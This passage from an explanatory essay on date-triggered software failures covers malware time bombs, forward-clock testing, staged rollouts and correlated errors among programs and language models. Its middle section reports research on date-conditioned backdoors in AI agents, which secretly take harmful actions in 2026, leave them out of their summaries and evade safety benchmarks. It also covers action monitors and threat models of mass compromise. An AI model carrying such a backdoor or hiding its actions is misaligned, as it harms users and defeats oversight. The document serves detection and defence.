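An attack in South Korea met nearly all the conditions for a synchronized failure because it took place in a single time zone during a working afternoon, but it may have had more than one start time. Brod (2013), in *South Korean Wipers and Spear Phishing E-mails*, examined a related program that would start at 3 p.m., though he did not confirm that the attackers had used it. The program would also have run at any later hour, so a computer that was off at 3 p.m. would not have been safe when switched on that evening.

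### Packages with dates in 2027 and 2028

In November 2025, the security company Socket reported nine harmful packages on NuGet, a public collection of ready-made code for Microsoft's .NET software. Developers had downloaded them 9,488 times. Most of the packages were for working with databases. In *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads*, Pandya (2025) found two start dates in these packages, 8 August 2027 and 29 November 2028. After its start date, a package has a 20% chance of shutting down the whole application each time the application uses the database.

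The 20% chance of a shutdown at each database operation does little to spread out the failures. At 100 operations a minute, the average application would shut down after about five operations, or three seconds. The probability of surviving 50 operations is 0.8⁵⁰, or about one in 70,000. Time zones would spread the failures out more, because the code for the 2027 date uses the computer's local time.

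A ninth package, for equipment that controls factory machinery, could crash applications as soon as it was installed and would stop doing so on 6 June 2028.

| Attack | Damage predicted | Damage reported |
|---|---|---|
| Michelangelo, 1992 | Up to 5 million PCs | About 2,000 PCs by that evening |
| CIH, 1999 | Limited, according to some analysts | About 600,000 computers in Turkey and South Korea alone |
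| South Korea, 2013 | None, because nobody outside knew of it | Up to 32,000 computers |
| NuGet packages | No estimate; 9,488 downloads | Both delayed dates are still in the future |

The number of downloads is a poor guide to the number of applications at risk. One company may download a package many times, and a developer may try it once and delete it.

### What a date does for attackers and investigators

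A delay gives harmful software time to spread before anyone sees damage, and a check before the date may find that everything works. The attacker also doesn't have to send a signal on the day. A signal might not arrive, or it might help someone trace its source. Repair is slow when many victims need help at once. A Korean antivirus company that normally received 200 calls a day had 2,500 in the two days after the CIH virus struck.

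A date fixed in the software puts the attacker at a disadvantage because it can't easily be changed. If somebody finds a copy early, the date becomes a deadline for everyone else to act, as CERT/CC made it in 1992. Socket found the NuGet packages 21 months before the first delayed date. Machines with wrong clocks may fail early and reveal the attack, as the two at Drexel could have done. When many computers fail at the same minute, investigators also know immediately to look for one cause.

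A long delay makes it harder to work out how the software got in. Pandya argues that tracing it becomes nearly impossible, because developers who installed a package in 2024 may have left by 2027. That claim seems too strong for companies that keep a history of changes to their code, which would normally show who added the package and when. It is more convincing for a small factory whose control program came from a contractor.

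### The same idea in an AI model

A date-conditioned backdoor is hidden behaviour in an AI model that a chosen date sets off. An analyst can't find the date by reading the code, because the behaviour comes from the model's weights. The model responds to whatever date is in its prompt, even if that date is wrong.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Hubinger and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that harmful behaviour tied to cues such as the year could survive ordinary safety training. The 2024 models produced harmful text, whereas the *SilentCall* experiment used agents, models that can take actions such as running commands on a computer.

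The test agents did software tasks correctly when the system prompt gave a year before 2026. When it gave 2026, they still did the task, but on at least 99.6% of requests they also took a harmful action the user had not requested. In the main test, none of their replies mentioned the harmful action, so a user who relied on an agent's own summary would have had no reason to be suspicious.

Pallakonda and colleagues compared the altered agents with agents trained in the same way but without the hidden behaviour. Four standard benchmarks of truthfulness, bias and safety also failed to reliably distinguish the two groups. These benchmarks measure a model's average behaviour under ordinary conditions, under which the altered agents behaved normally.

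### Checking what an agent does

The most practical check screened each action before it took effect. A small, fast program first classified the action as safe, doubtful or critical based on the action alone. A language model then read the conversation that led to each critical action and assessed whether the user's request justified it.

| Check on 10,007 actions | Harmful actions caught | Legitimate actions flagged | Average delay |
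|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 milliseconds |
| Both stages, recommended version | 100% | 1.73% | 520 milliseconds |
| Both stages, commercial model as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 milliseconds |

The 100% result comes from a single harmful action placed in different conversations. The check recognised that action reliably whatever surrounded it, but the test did not measure how many other kinds of harmful action it would catch. It is encouraging that the first stage had not seen this action in training, but this is still only one example. The false-alarm rate is better supported because the legitimate actions included thousands of different commands. All the agents came from one family of models, and the only trigger was the year.

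A rate of 1.73% means about 17 false alarms for every 1,000 legitimate actions. At a company with 1,000 requests a day, almost every alarm before the trigger date would be false, and staff who see 17 false alarms a day may start to approve everything. On the date, they would see about 1,000 more alarms, which would be hard to miss. But that helps only if the check holds each flagged action until someone decides whether to allow it. If the check only records the action, the first harm will already have happened when staff see a useful alarm.

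The delay would probably be shorter in normal use than in the test. The test mixture contained many harmful actions, all of which went to the slower second stage, so that stage handled 42.9% of all actions. Without harmful actions, it would handle about 16%.

The altered agents sometimes acted early. In five of the six versions tested, 0.2% to 0.6% of requests with an earlier year set off the harmful action. At those rates, an agent handling 1,000 requests a day would take two to six harmful actions daily before its start date, and a check on actions could catch them. The sixth version made no such mistakes in 1,000 requests.

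Anyone with a copy of the weights can look for these early actions. When Pallakonda and colleagues greatly increased the randomness of the agents' output, the harmful action appeared on 2% to 4% of requests with an earlier year. It never appeared in 12,000 attempts with agents trained without it. However, a customer testing an unfamiliar model would not know which action to look for, as the researchers did.

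A third method compares the models' weights. The altered models' weights had moved further from the original model's than the clean ones' had, by a factor of 2.2 for the smaller model and 1.5 for the larger. An investigator must train a clean model in the same way as the suspect one to make this comparison, so the method suits organisations that distribute models better than those that use them.

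### Would every copy act at once?

For all instances to act together, they must have the same altered weights, receive the date, get a relevant request and have permission to take the action. An instance does nothing until a person or program sends it a request, so matching dates do not make every instance act instantly.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 instances of an altered model. In the first hour of the trigger date, 80% have the date in their prompts, half of those receive a relevant request, and a quarter of those have permission to do harm:

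$$10{,}000 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.25 = 1{,}000$$

If the rest receive requests later in the day, the total rises to 2,000. The other 8,000 have the same hidden behaviour but either never receive the date or cannot carry out the action.

If a provider supplies the date in UTC, the hidden behaviour would start for all its customers at the same moment, but on companies' own servers set to local time, it could start at different times over about a day. If the trigger date is 1 January, a public holiday, agents that wait for office staff might not act until work resumes, while automated programs could act just after midnight.

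Replacing models would reduce the number further. Many AI models stay in service for only a year or two, so a distant date could arrive after most customers have moved to another model. This protection is weaker for companies that run an open model themselves, because nobody else can retire their copy.

Permission makes the largest difference to the harm. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, compares what the same hidden rule could do in four settings:

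| Setting | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Chat model with no tools | Misleading text |
| Isolated agent with a restorable workspace | Damage to that workspace until someone restores it |
| Networked agents with shared memory, broad permissions and no independent backups | Damage to many systems together, which may return after repair |
| Networked agents with narrow permissions, checked updates and protected backups | An isolated failure |

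Matsuoka argues that large-scale destruction requires several conditions at once. A hidden rule must survive until something triggers it, and the trigger must affect enough agents. The agents must have the authority to act and a valuable target within reach, and recovery must fail. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the large-scale result but may not prevent the first harmful action.

A hidden rule that takes effect on a set date can be hard to remove because inspecting the model may miss it. Withholding the date is impractical, since most assistants need it for ordinary work. Some protections do not depend on finding the rule or guessing the date, such as limits on an agent's actions enforced by software outside the model, and backups that the agent's own account cannot alter.

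Researchers have demonstrated each part separately, and Matsuoka concludes that the parts could be combined, but he adds that this is not evidence that anyone has combined them. In the material he reviewed up to 5 August 2026, he found no publicly documented case of the complete sequence. His review was selective, and it covered hidden rules with any kind of trigger, not only dates. The lack of cases is good evidence that no such attack had caused widely noticed damage by then, but much weaker evidence that no altered model was in use, since a model waiting for a later date would have caused no incident to report.

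## Testing ahead, staggering and diversity as protection

A synchronized failure happens only if the copies share a flaw, read the same time, run the flawed code at that time, and have nothing to stagger or contain the failures. An operator can prevent one by removing any of these conditions. Testing can find the flaw in advance, diversity makes it less likely that every copy has it, staggering makes the copies run the flawed code at different times, and containment limits the damage once some copies have failed.

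### Setting the clock forward

Testing with a future date removes the shared flaw, provided somebody fixes what the test finds. The computer maker Digital gave owners of its OpenVMS machines a procedure for year 2000 tests:

1. Check that software licences will not expire during the test.
2. Back up every disk and run the test on the copies.
3. Disconnect the machine from the network and stop any program that synchronizes its clock.
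4. Start the machine with a future date and run the tests across dates such as 31 December 1999 and 29 February 2000.
5. Put the original disks back and restart with the correct time.

Without step 3, a time server could reset the test machine to the current date, or the machine could pass its future date to the rest of the network. MC Press Online's *Don't Touch That System Date* warned that passwords could expire during a test, and that a job scheduler left running might malfunction after testers set the clock back. ESJ's *The Need for Year 2000 Testing* (1999), written by a consultancy's marketing director, preferred tools that simulate the date without resetting the system clock. That avoids most side effects but does not reveal faults in the operating system or the clock.

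Linux developers still test software by setting clocks ahead. Debian expects to support its current release until about June 2028, so one of its developers set a clock to 10 June 2028 and tried to build every package. Debian's *MBF* (2024) reports that around 50 failed, some because their tests relied on certificates that would have expired. *Open-Source Community Tackling Y2K38 Epoch* (DeMaio, 2026) describes a similar exercise at openSUSE with the clock set to 2038. Compilers, editors and Python libraries failed, and in some cases the machine could no longer correctly report how long it had been running.

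Outside services are a weakness of these tests because their clocks stay on today's date. Some Debian packages contacted a website during the build, and the site's certificate looked expired to a machine with its clock set to 2028. This was a false alarm because the site will have a new certificate by then. A false pass is more dangerous. A shop's software may pass a test with its clock set to 2038 because the bank's system it connects to is still on today's date, and then fail when 2038 arrives and the bank's system fails.

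A test also covers only the dates somebody tries. Compton's *Running your code in the future* points out that a year has about 32 million seconds. It passes on another article's suggestion to run a program's tests continuously with the date set 90 days ahead, which gives 90 days' warning of any date fault the tests can detect. Running an hour-long set of tests for every day of the next ten years would take about five months of computer time. Neither approach catches a wrong result that no test checks, such as the miscalculated ages in the British hospital laboratories.

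### Changing the date in a prompt

A tester can apply the same method to an AI model by changing the date in its prompt. The new date has to replace the old one everywhere the model might see it, including the chat template, tool output and file timestamps. The tester sends the same requests with today's date and with future dates, then compares the results. Zahran and colleagues found that even a one-day change can switch a few answers between right and wrong, so the tester needs several ordinary dates for comparison. An agent should run in an isolated copy of its workspace, since the test may trigger a harmful action.

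Testing a model with simulated future dates can reveal that it refuses to work on some dates, miscalculates deadlines across the end of a year, or has a backdoor triggered by the date. A trigger that lasts a whole year, like the one in the *SilentCall* agents, would probably show up in the first few tests set in that year. A single-day trigger is harder to find. A large company could afford to send 200 requests for every day of the next three years, about 219,000 in total, but the hidden behaviour might appear only with a request that isn't among the 200.

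Setting the date forward in a test cannot reveal the effect of an event that has not happened. For example, the next American president takes office on 20 January 2029. If a tester tells today's model that it is 1 February 2029 and asks who the president is, the tester has no correct answer to check the response against. The test can show whether the model runs a search instead of relying on its stored answer, but the search will return pages from the present.

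Events that have already happened are better for testing how a model handles outdated facts. For example, a tester can give a model with a June 2026 cutoff the true date, ask about the October vote on leap seconds, and count how often it searches and answers correctly.

### Rolling out changes in stages

Many operators install a new version on a few machines, wait, and then install it on more. A flaw that shows up immediately then affects only those first few machines. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) lists extra deployment stages and acceptance checks among the changes the company made afterwards.

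A staged rollout can install a latent fault in every copy without anyone noticing. On 29 May 2025, Google began installing new code, region by region, in the system that checks requests to its cloud services. Willison (2025) quotes Google's explanation that the faulty part never ran during the rollout because it needed a particular policy change to trigger it. That change came on 12 June. Policy data spreads worldwide almost instantly, according to the copy of Google's report posted by Ventrata, a customer. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) compares the rollout to laying land mines in one region after another.

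Google could also have introduced the policy change gradually. A calendar date can't be introduced gradually unless machines are given different clocks. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, had a real case of the leap-day bug from the yearly licence example. According to Microsoft's *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th, 2012* (2012), a program on each virtual machine hit this bug when it tried to create a one-year certificate on 29 February 2012, and stopped. Microsoft was partway through a staged rollout, but both the old and new versions had the bug. Clusters that were being updated failed sooner because the update restarted the step that created certificates.

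### Random delays

Random delays address the third condition, that the flawed code runs everywhere at once. They also prevent overload, since people tend to schedule daily jobs for midnight. Google's *Distributed Periodic Scheduling with Cron* gives the example of 30 teams in one data centre each starting a job with thousands of workers at that time. Google lets users type a question mark instead of an hour or minute, and the system picks a value that differs from job to job. Launches were still very uneven, partly because some jobs have to run at a fixed time.

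YouTube's stored copies of popular data expired after 24 hours, which made many machines recalculate them at the same time. High Scalability's *YouTube Strategy* says YouTube fixed this by using a random lifetime of between 18 and 30 hours.

*RFC 9773* (Gable) defines a standard way for a certificate issuer to suggest a renewal window. The customer's program picks a random moment within it. If 10,000 certificates share a 24-hour window, about seven come up for renewal each minute. If the renewal program is broken, about 417 attempts will have failed after an hour, but the old certificates will still be valid and engineers will have time to act. Random delays do not help against a fault that affects running programs the moment the date changes.

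### Machines that run a week ahead

An operator can also break the second condition by giving a few machines a future date. Suppose 100 of 10,000 identical machines run a week ahead, and all have a fault that will stop them when their clocks reach 29 February 2028. The 100 fail on 22 February, and the rest keep working. If engineers need three days to prepare a fix and can install it on 2,475 machines a day, they finish on the night of the 28th. If they need five days to prepare it, they reach only 4,950 machines in time and the other 4,950 fail.

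Testing a week ahead leaves too little time for some repairs. New York's wireless network was not fully back until 11 days after the 2019 GPS rollover. The lead time should be longer than the slowest repair the operator might face.

One hundred machines are usually enough to expose a fault that affects every copy, but some faults need an unusual task as well as a date. If each machine has a probability *p* of running that task during the week, the chance that at least one of the 100 reveals the fault is:

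$$1 - (1 - p)^{100}$$

This is 63% for *p* = 0.01 and over 99% for *p* = 0.05.

Test machines with their clocks set ahead can't safely serve customers, because they would put false dates on records and reject certificates due for renewal that week, and other computers might refuse their logins. It is more practical to send them copies of real requests and discard their output. This requires about 1% more hardware, plus the work of keeping the machines separate. Testing GPS receivers also requires extra equipment, because the satellites will still broadcast the present week number.

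The same arrangement could help with AI models. Instances given a date one week ahead and copies of real requests would reach a backdoor's start date a week early, so nobody would have to guess that date. The instances would have to be isolated so that they couldn't affect real systems, and giving them customers' requests would raise privacy questions.

### Twenty-seven programs with the same mistakes

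Diversity means doing the same job with different programs, in the hope that they have different flaws. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, the versions run together, and the system uses the majority answer. If the programs fail independently, three versions that each fail on one input in a thousand will produce a wrong majority on about three inputs in a million.

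Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests before it ran on one million more. The researchers compared its results with those of a separate program that had already been through several million tests.

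The programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more failed on the same input in 1,255 tests:

| Programs that failed together | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

To test independence, Knight and Leveson used each program's own failure rate to calculate the probability that more than one would fail on a given input. That probability implies about 126 such tests in a million. The difference between 1,255 and 126, measured in standard deviations, is:

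$$z \approx \frac{1255 - 126}{\sqrt{126}} \approx 100$$

A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand afterwards. The programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, and more than one student remembered that the angle between them could be 0 degrees but forgot that it could also be 180. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases. Programmers who have never met can likewise forget the 400-year leap rule, and their programs will then fail on the same day.

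Algirdas Avižienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment had used casual methods, too little testing and a small problem. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' experiments with published failure rates, and that the critics' main study had not tested independence. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, later tested 20 programs and also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. The reply is convincing on the narrow question of independence. All these experiments used students, so it remained open whether professionals would share fewer mistakes.

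The reply also contains the best evidence in favour of diversity. A single program failed on an average of 0.0007 of inputs, and a group of three failed on 0.00004, roughly 18 times less often. The usual calculation, which assumes that programs fail independently, gives about 0.000001 for a group of three when applied to the published failure rates. It would therefore have underestimated the group's failure rate by a factor of about 40.

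The main objection to writing several versions of a program used to be the price, since N versions cost about N times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write and that people have begun experimenting with multiple versions again. But if one model writes every version, they may all share its mistakes.

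### Shared errors among language models

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where two models were both wrong. They then counted how often the pair had chosen the same wrong answer:

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
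|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, which makes the two best models less useful for checking each other.

The chance figures assume that all wrong answers are equally plausible, which is rarely true of a good exam question. Some official answers may also be mistaken, so two good models would both be marked wrong for giving the correct answer. These effects could exaggerate the correlation between models, but a checker also encounters plausible wrong answers in real work.

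Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer instead used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none.

Research from 2026 points the same way. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* asked how many independent judges a panel of nine models was worth. With an average correlation of 0.391 between the models' errors, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gives:

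$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found no consistent benefit from choosing a different model family, and retraining the same model with a different random seed added only about a tenth of an independent judge. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) had more success by measuring which models made the same errors. Replacing one or two of the six most accurate models with weaker but less similar ones improved both the panel's accuracy and its diversity.

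A second model can still be a useful checker. Suppose a model gets 1,000 of 10,000 four-choice questions wrong, and a checker gets 500 of those wrong too. If both models choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those 500, then 300 mistakes pass unnoticed and the other 700 show up as disagreements. If the checker instead chose among the three wrong answers at random, about 167 would pass unnoticed. It is therefore worth rechecking answers on which the models disagree, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

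How useful a second model is as a backup depends on the fault. A model from another provider can take over when the usual one is retired, if the customer has already tested it. It may also avoid mistakes caused by a new date in the prompt, since different models' scores did not rise and fall together in tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. It helps little when a fact has changed after both models' training cutoffs, unless one of them searches for current information.

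### Containing a failure

Containment addresses the fourth condition and does not require anyone to find the flaw in advance. In Azure's leap day failure, automatic repair was the first danger. If a new virtual machine failed to start three times, with a 25-minute wait each time, the control software treated the server as broken and moved its virtual machines to healthy servers. The moved machines then needed new certificates, failed in the same way and made more servers look broken.

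Microsoft's software was set to stop automatic repairs and updates in a cluster of about 1,000 servers when the number that looked faulty reached a limit. Some clusters reached it 75 minutes after midnight UTC, and staff found the bug less than an hour and a half later. They then blocked customers everywhere from starting or changing applications, to avoid disturbing the ones already running. An operator of AI agents can similarly limit how many actions the agents take before a person has to approve more, but a limit that is too low will stop work on ordinary busy days.

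Manual operation keeps the most urgent work going when computers fail. GAO's guide to the year 2000 changeover told agencies to rehearse their plans, and GAO's *Y2K Lessons Learned* later recommended that they continue contingency planning. Rehearsal shows how little of the work people can do by hand. If a system handles 10,000 claims a day and 40 employees can each handle 25, they can process only a tenth of the claims, so someone has to decide in advance which ones to process. A company that has replaced its claims staff with AI agents may not have 40 people who know how to process claims by hand.

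Operators need a tested way to restore service when every copy has failed. SoftBank recovered in 2018 by returning to an older version, but this would not have helped Azure, whose older version had the same bug. If the date in an AI model's prompt triggers a fault, the provider could temporarily supply an earlier date. This would break scheduling and reminders, but might stop the harmful behaviour while engineers looked for the cause.

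A rushed fix can make an outage worse. Seven Azure clusters had only just begun the update, and Microsoft decided to return them to the older software with the leap-day bug corrected. It tested the package on one server without checking the network connection, then installed it on all the servers at once. The package contained an incompatible networking component and disconnected every virtual machine in those clusters, including those that had been healthy. Microsoft did not report all services healthy until more than a day after the leap-day bug struck.

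### The case for identical systems

Those seven clusters also illustrate the argument for uniformity. Clusters that already had the new version, or nearly did, recovered after one correction. Clusters with a mixture of versions needed a special package, which caused the second outage.

An operator with one program has one list of faults to watch, one set of tests to run and one correction to install. With three programs, everything has to be done three times, and each may have its own failure dates, as u-blox's seven pivot weeks do. Suppose any program has a 10% chance of containing a fault that stops it on a certain date, independently of the others. For 10,000 machines, the choice looks like this:

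| | One program | Three programs, a third of the machines each |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of machines that fail | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that any fail | 10% | 27% |
| Chance that all fail | 10% | 0.1% |

Diversity leaves the average unchanged and makes at least one failure more likely, but it greatly reduces the chance of all the systems failing together. The 0.1% is too optimistic if the programmers make the same mistakes, as those in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. A mobile network that must keep emergency calls working may still find diversity worth the money, particularly if cities meant to back each other up run different software. A small firm with one engineer will probably be safer running the same software everywhere and installing fixes promptly.
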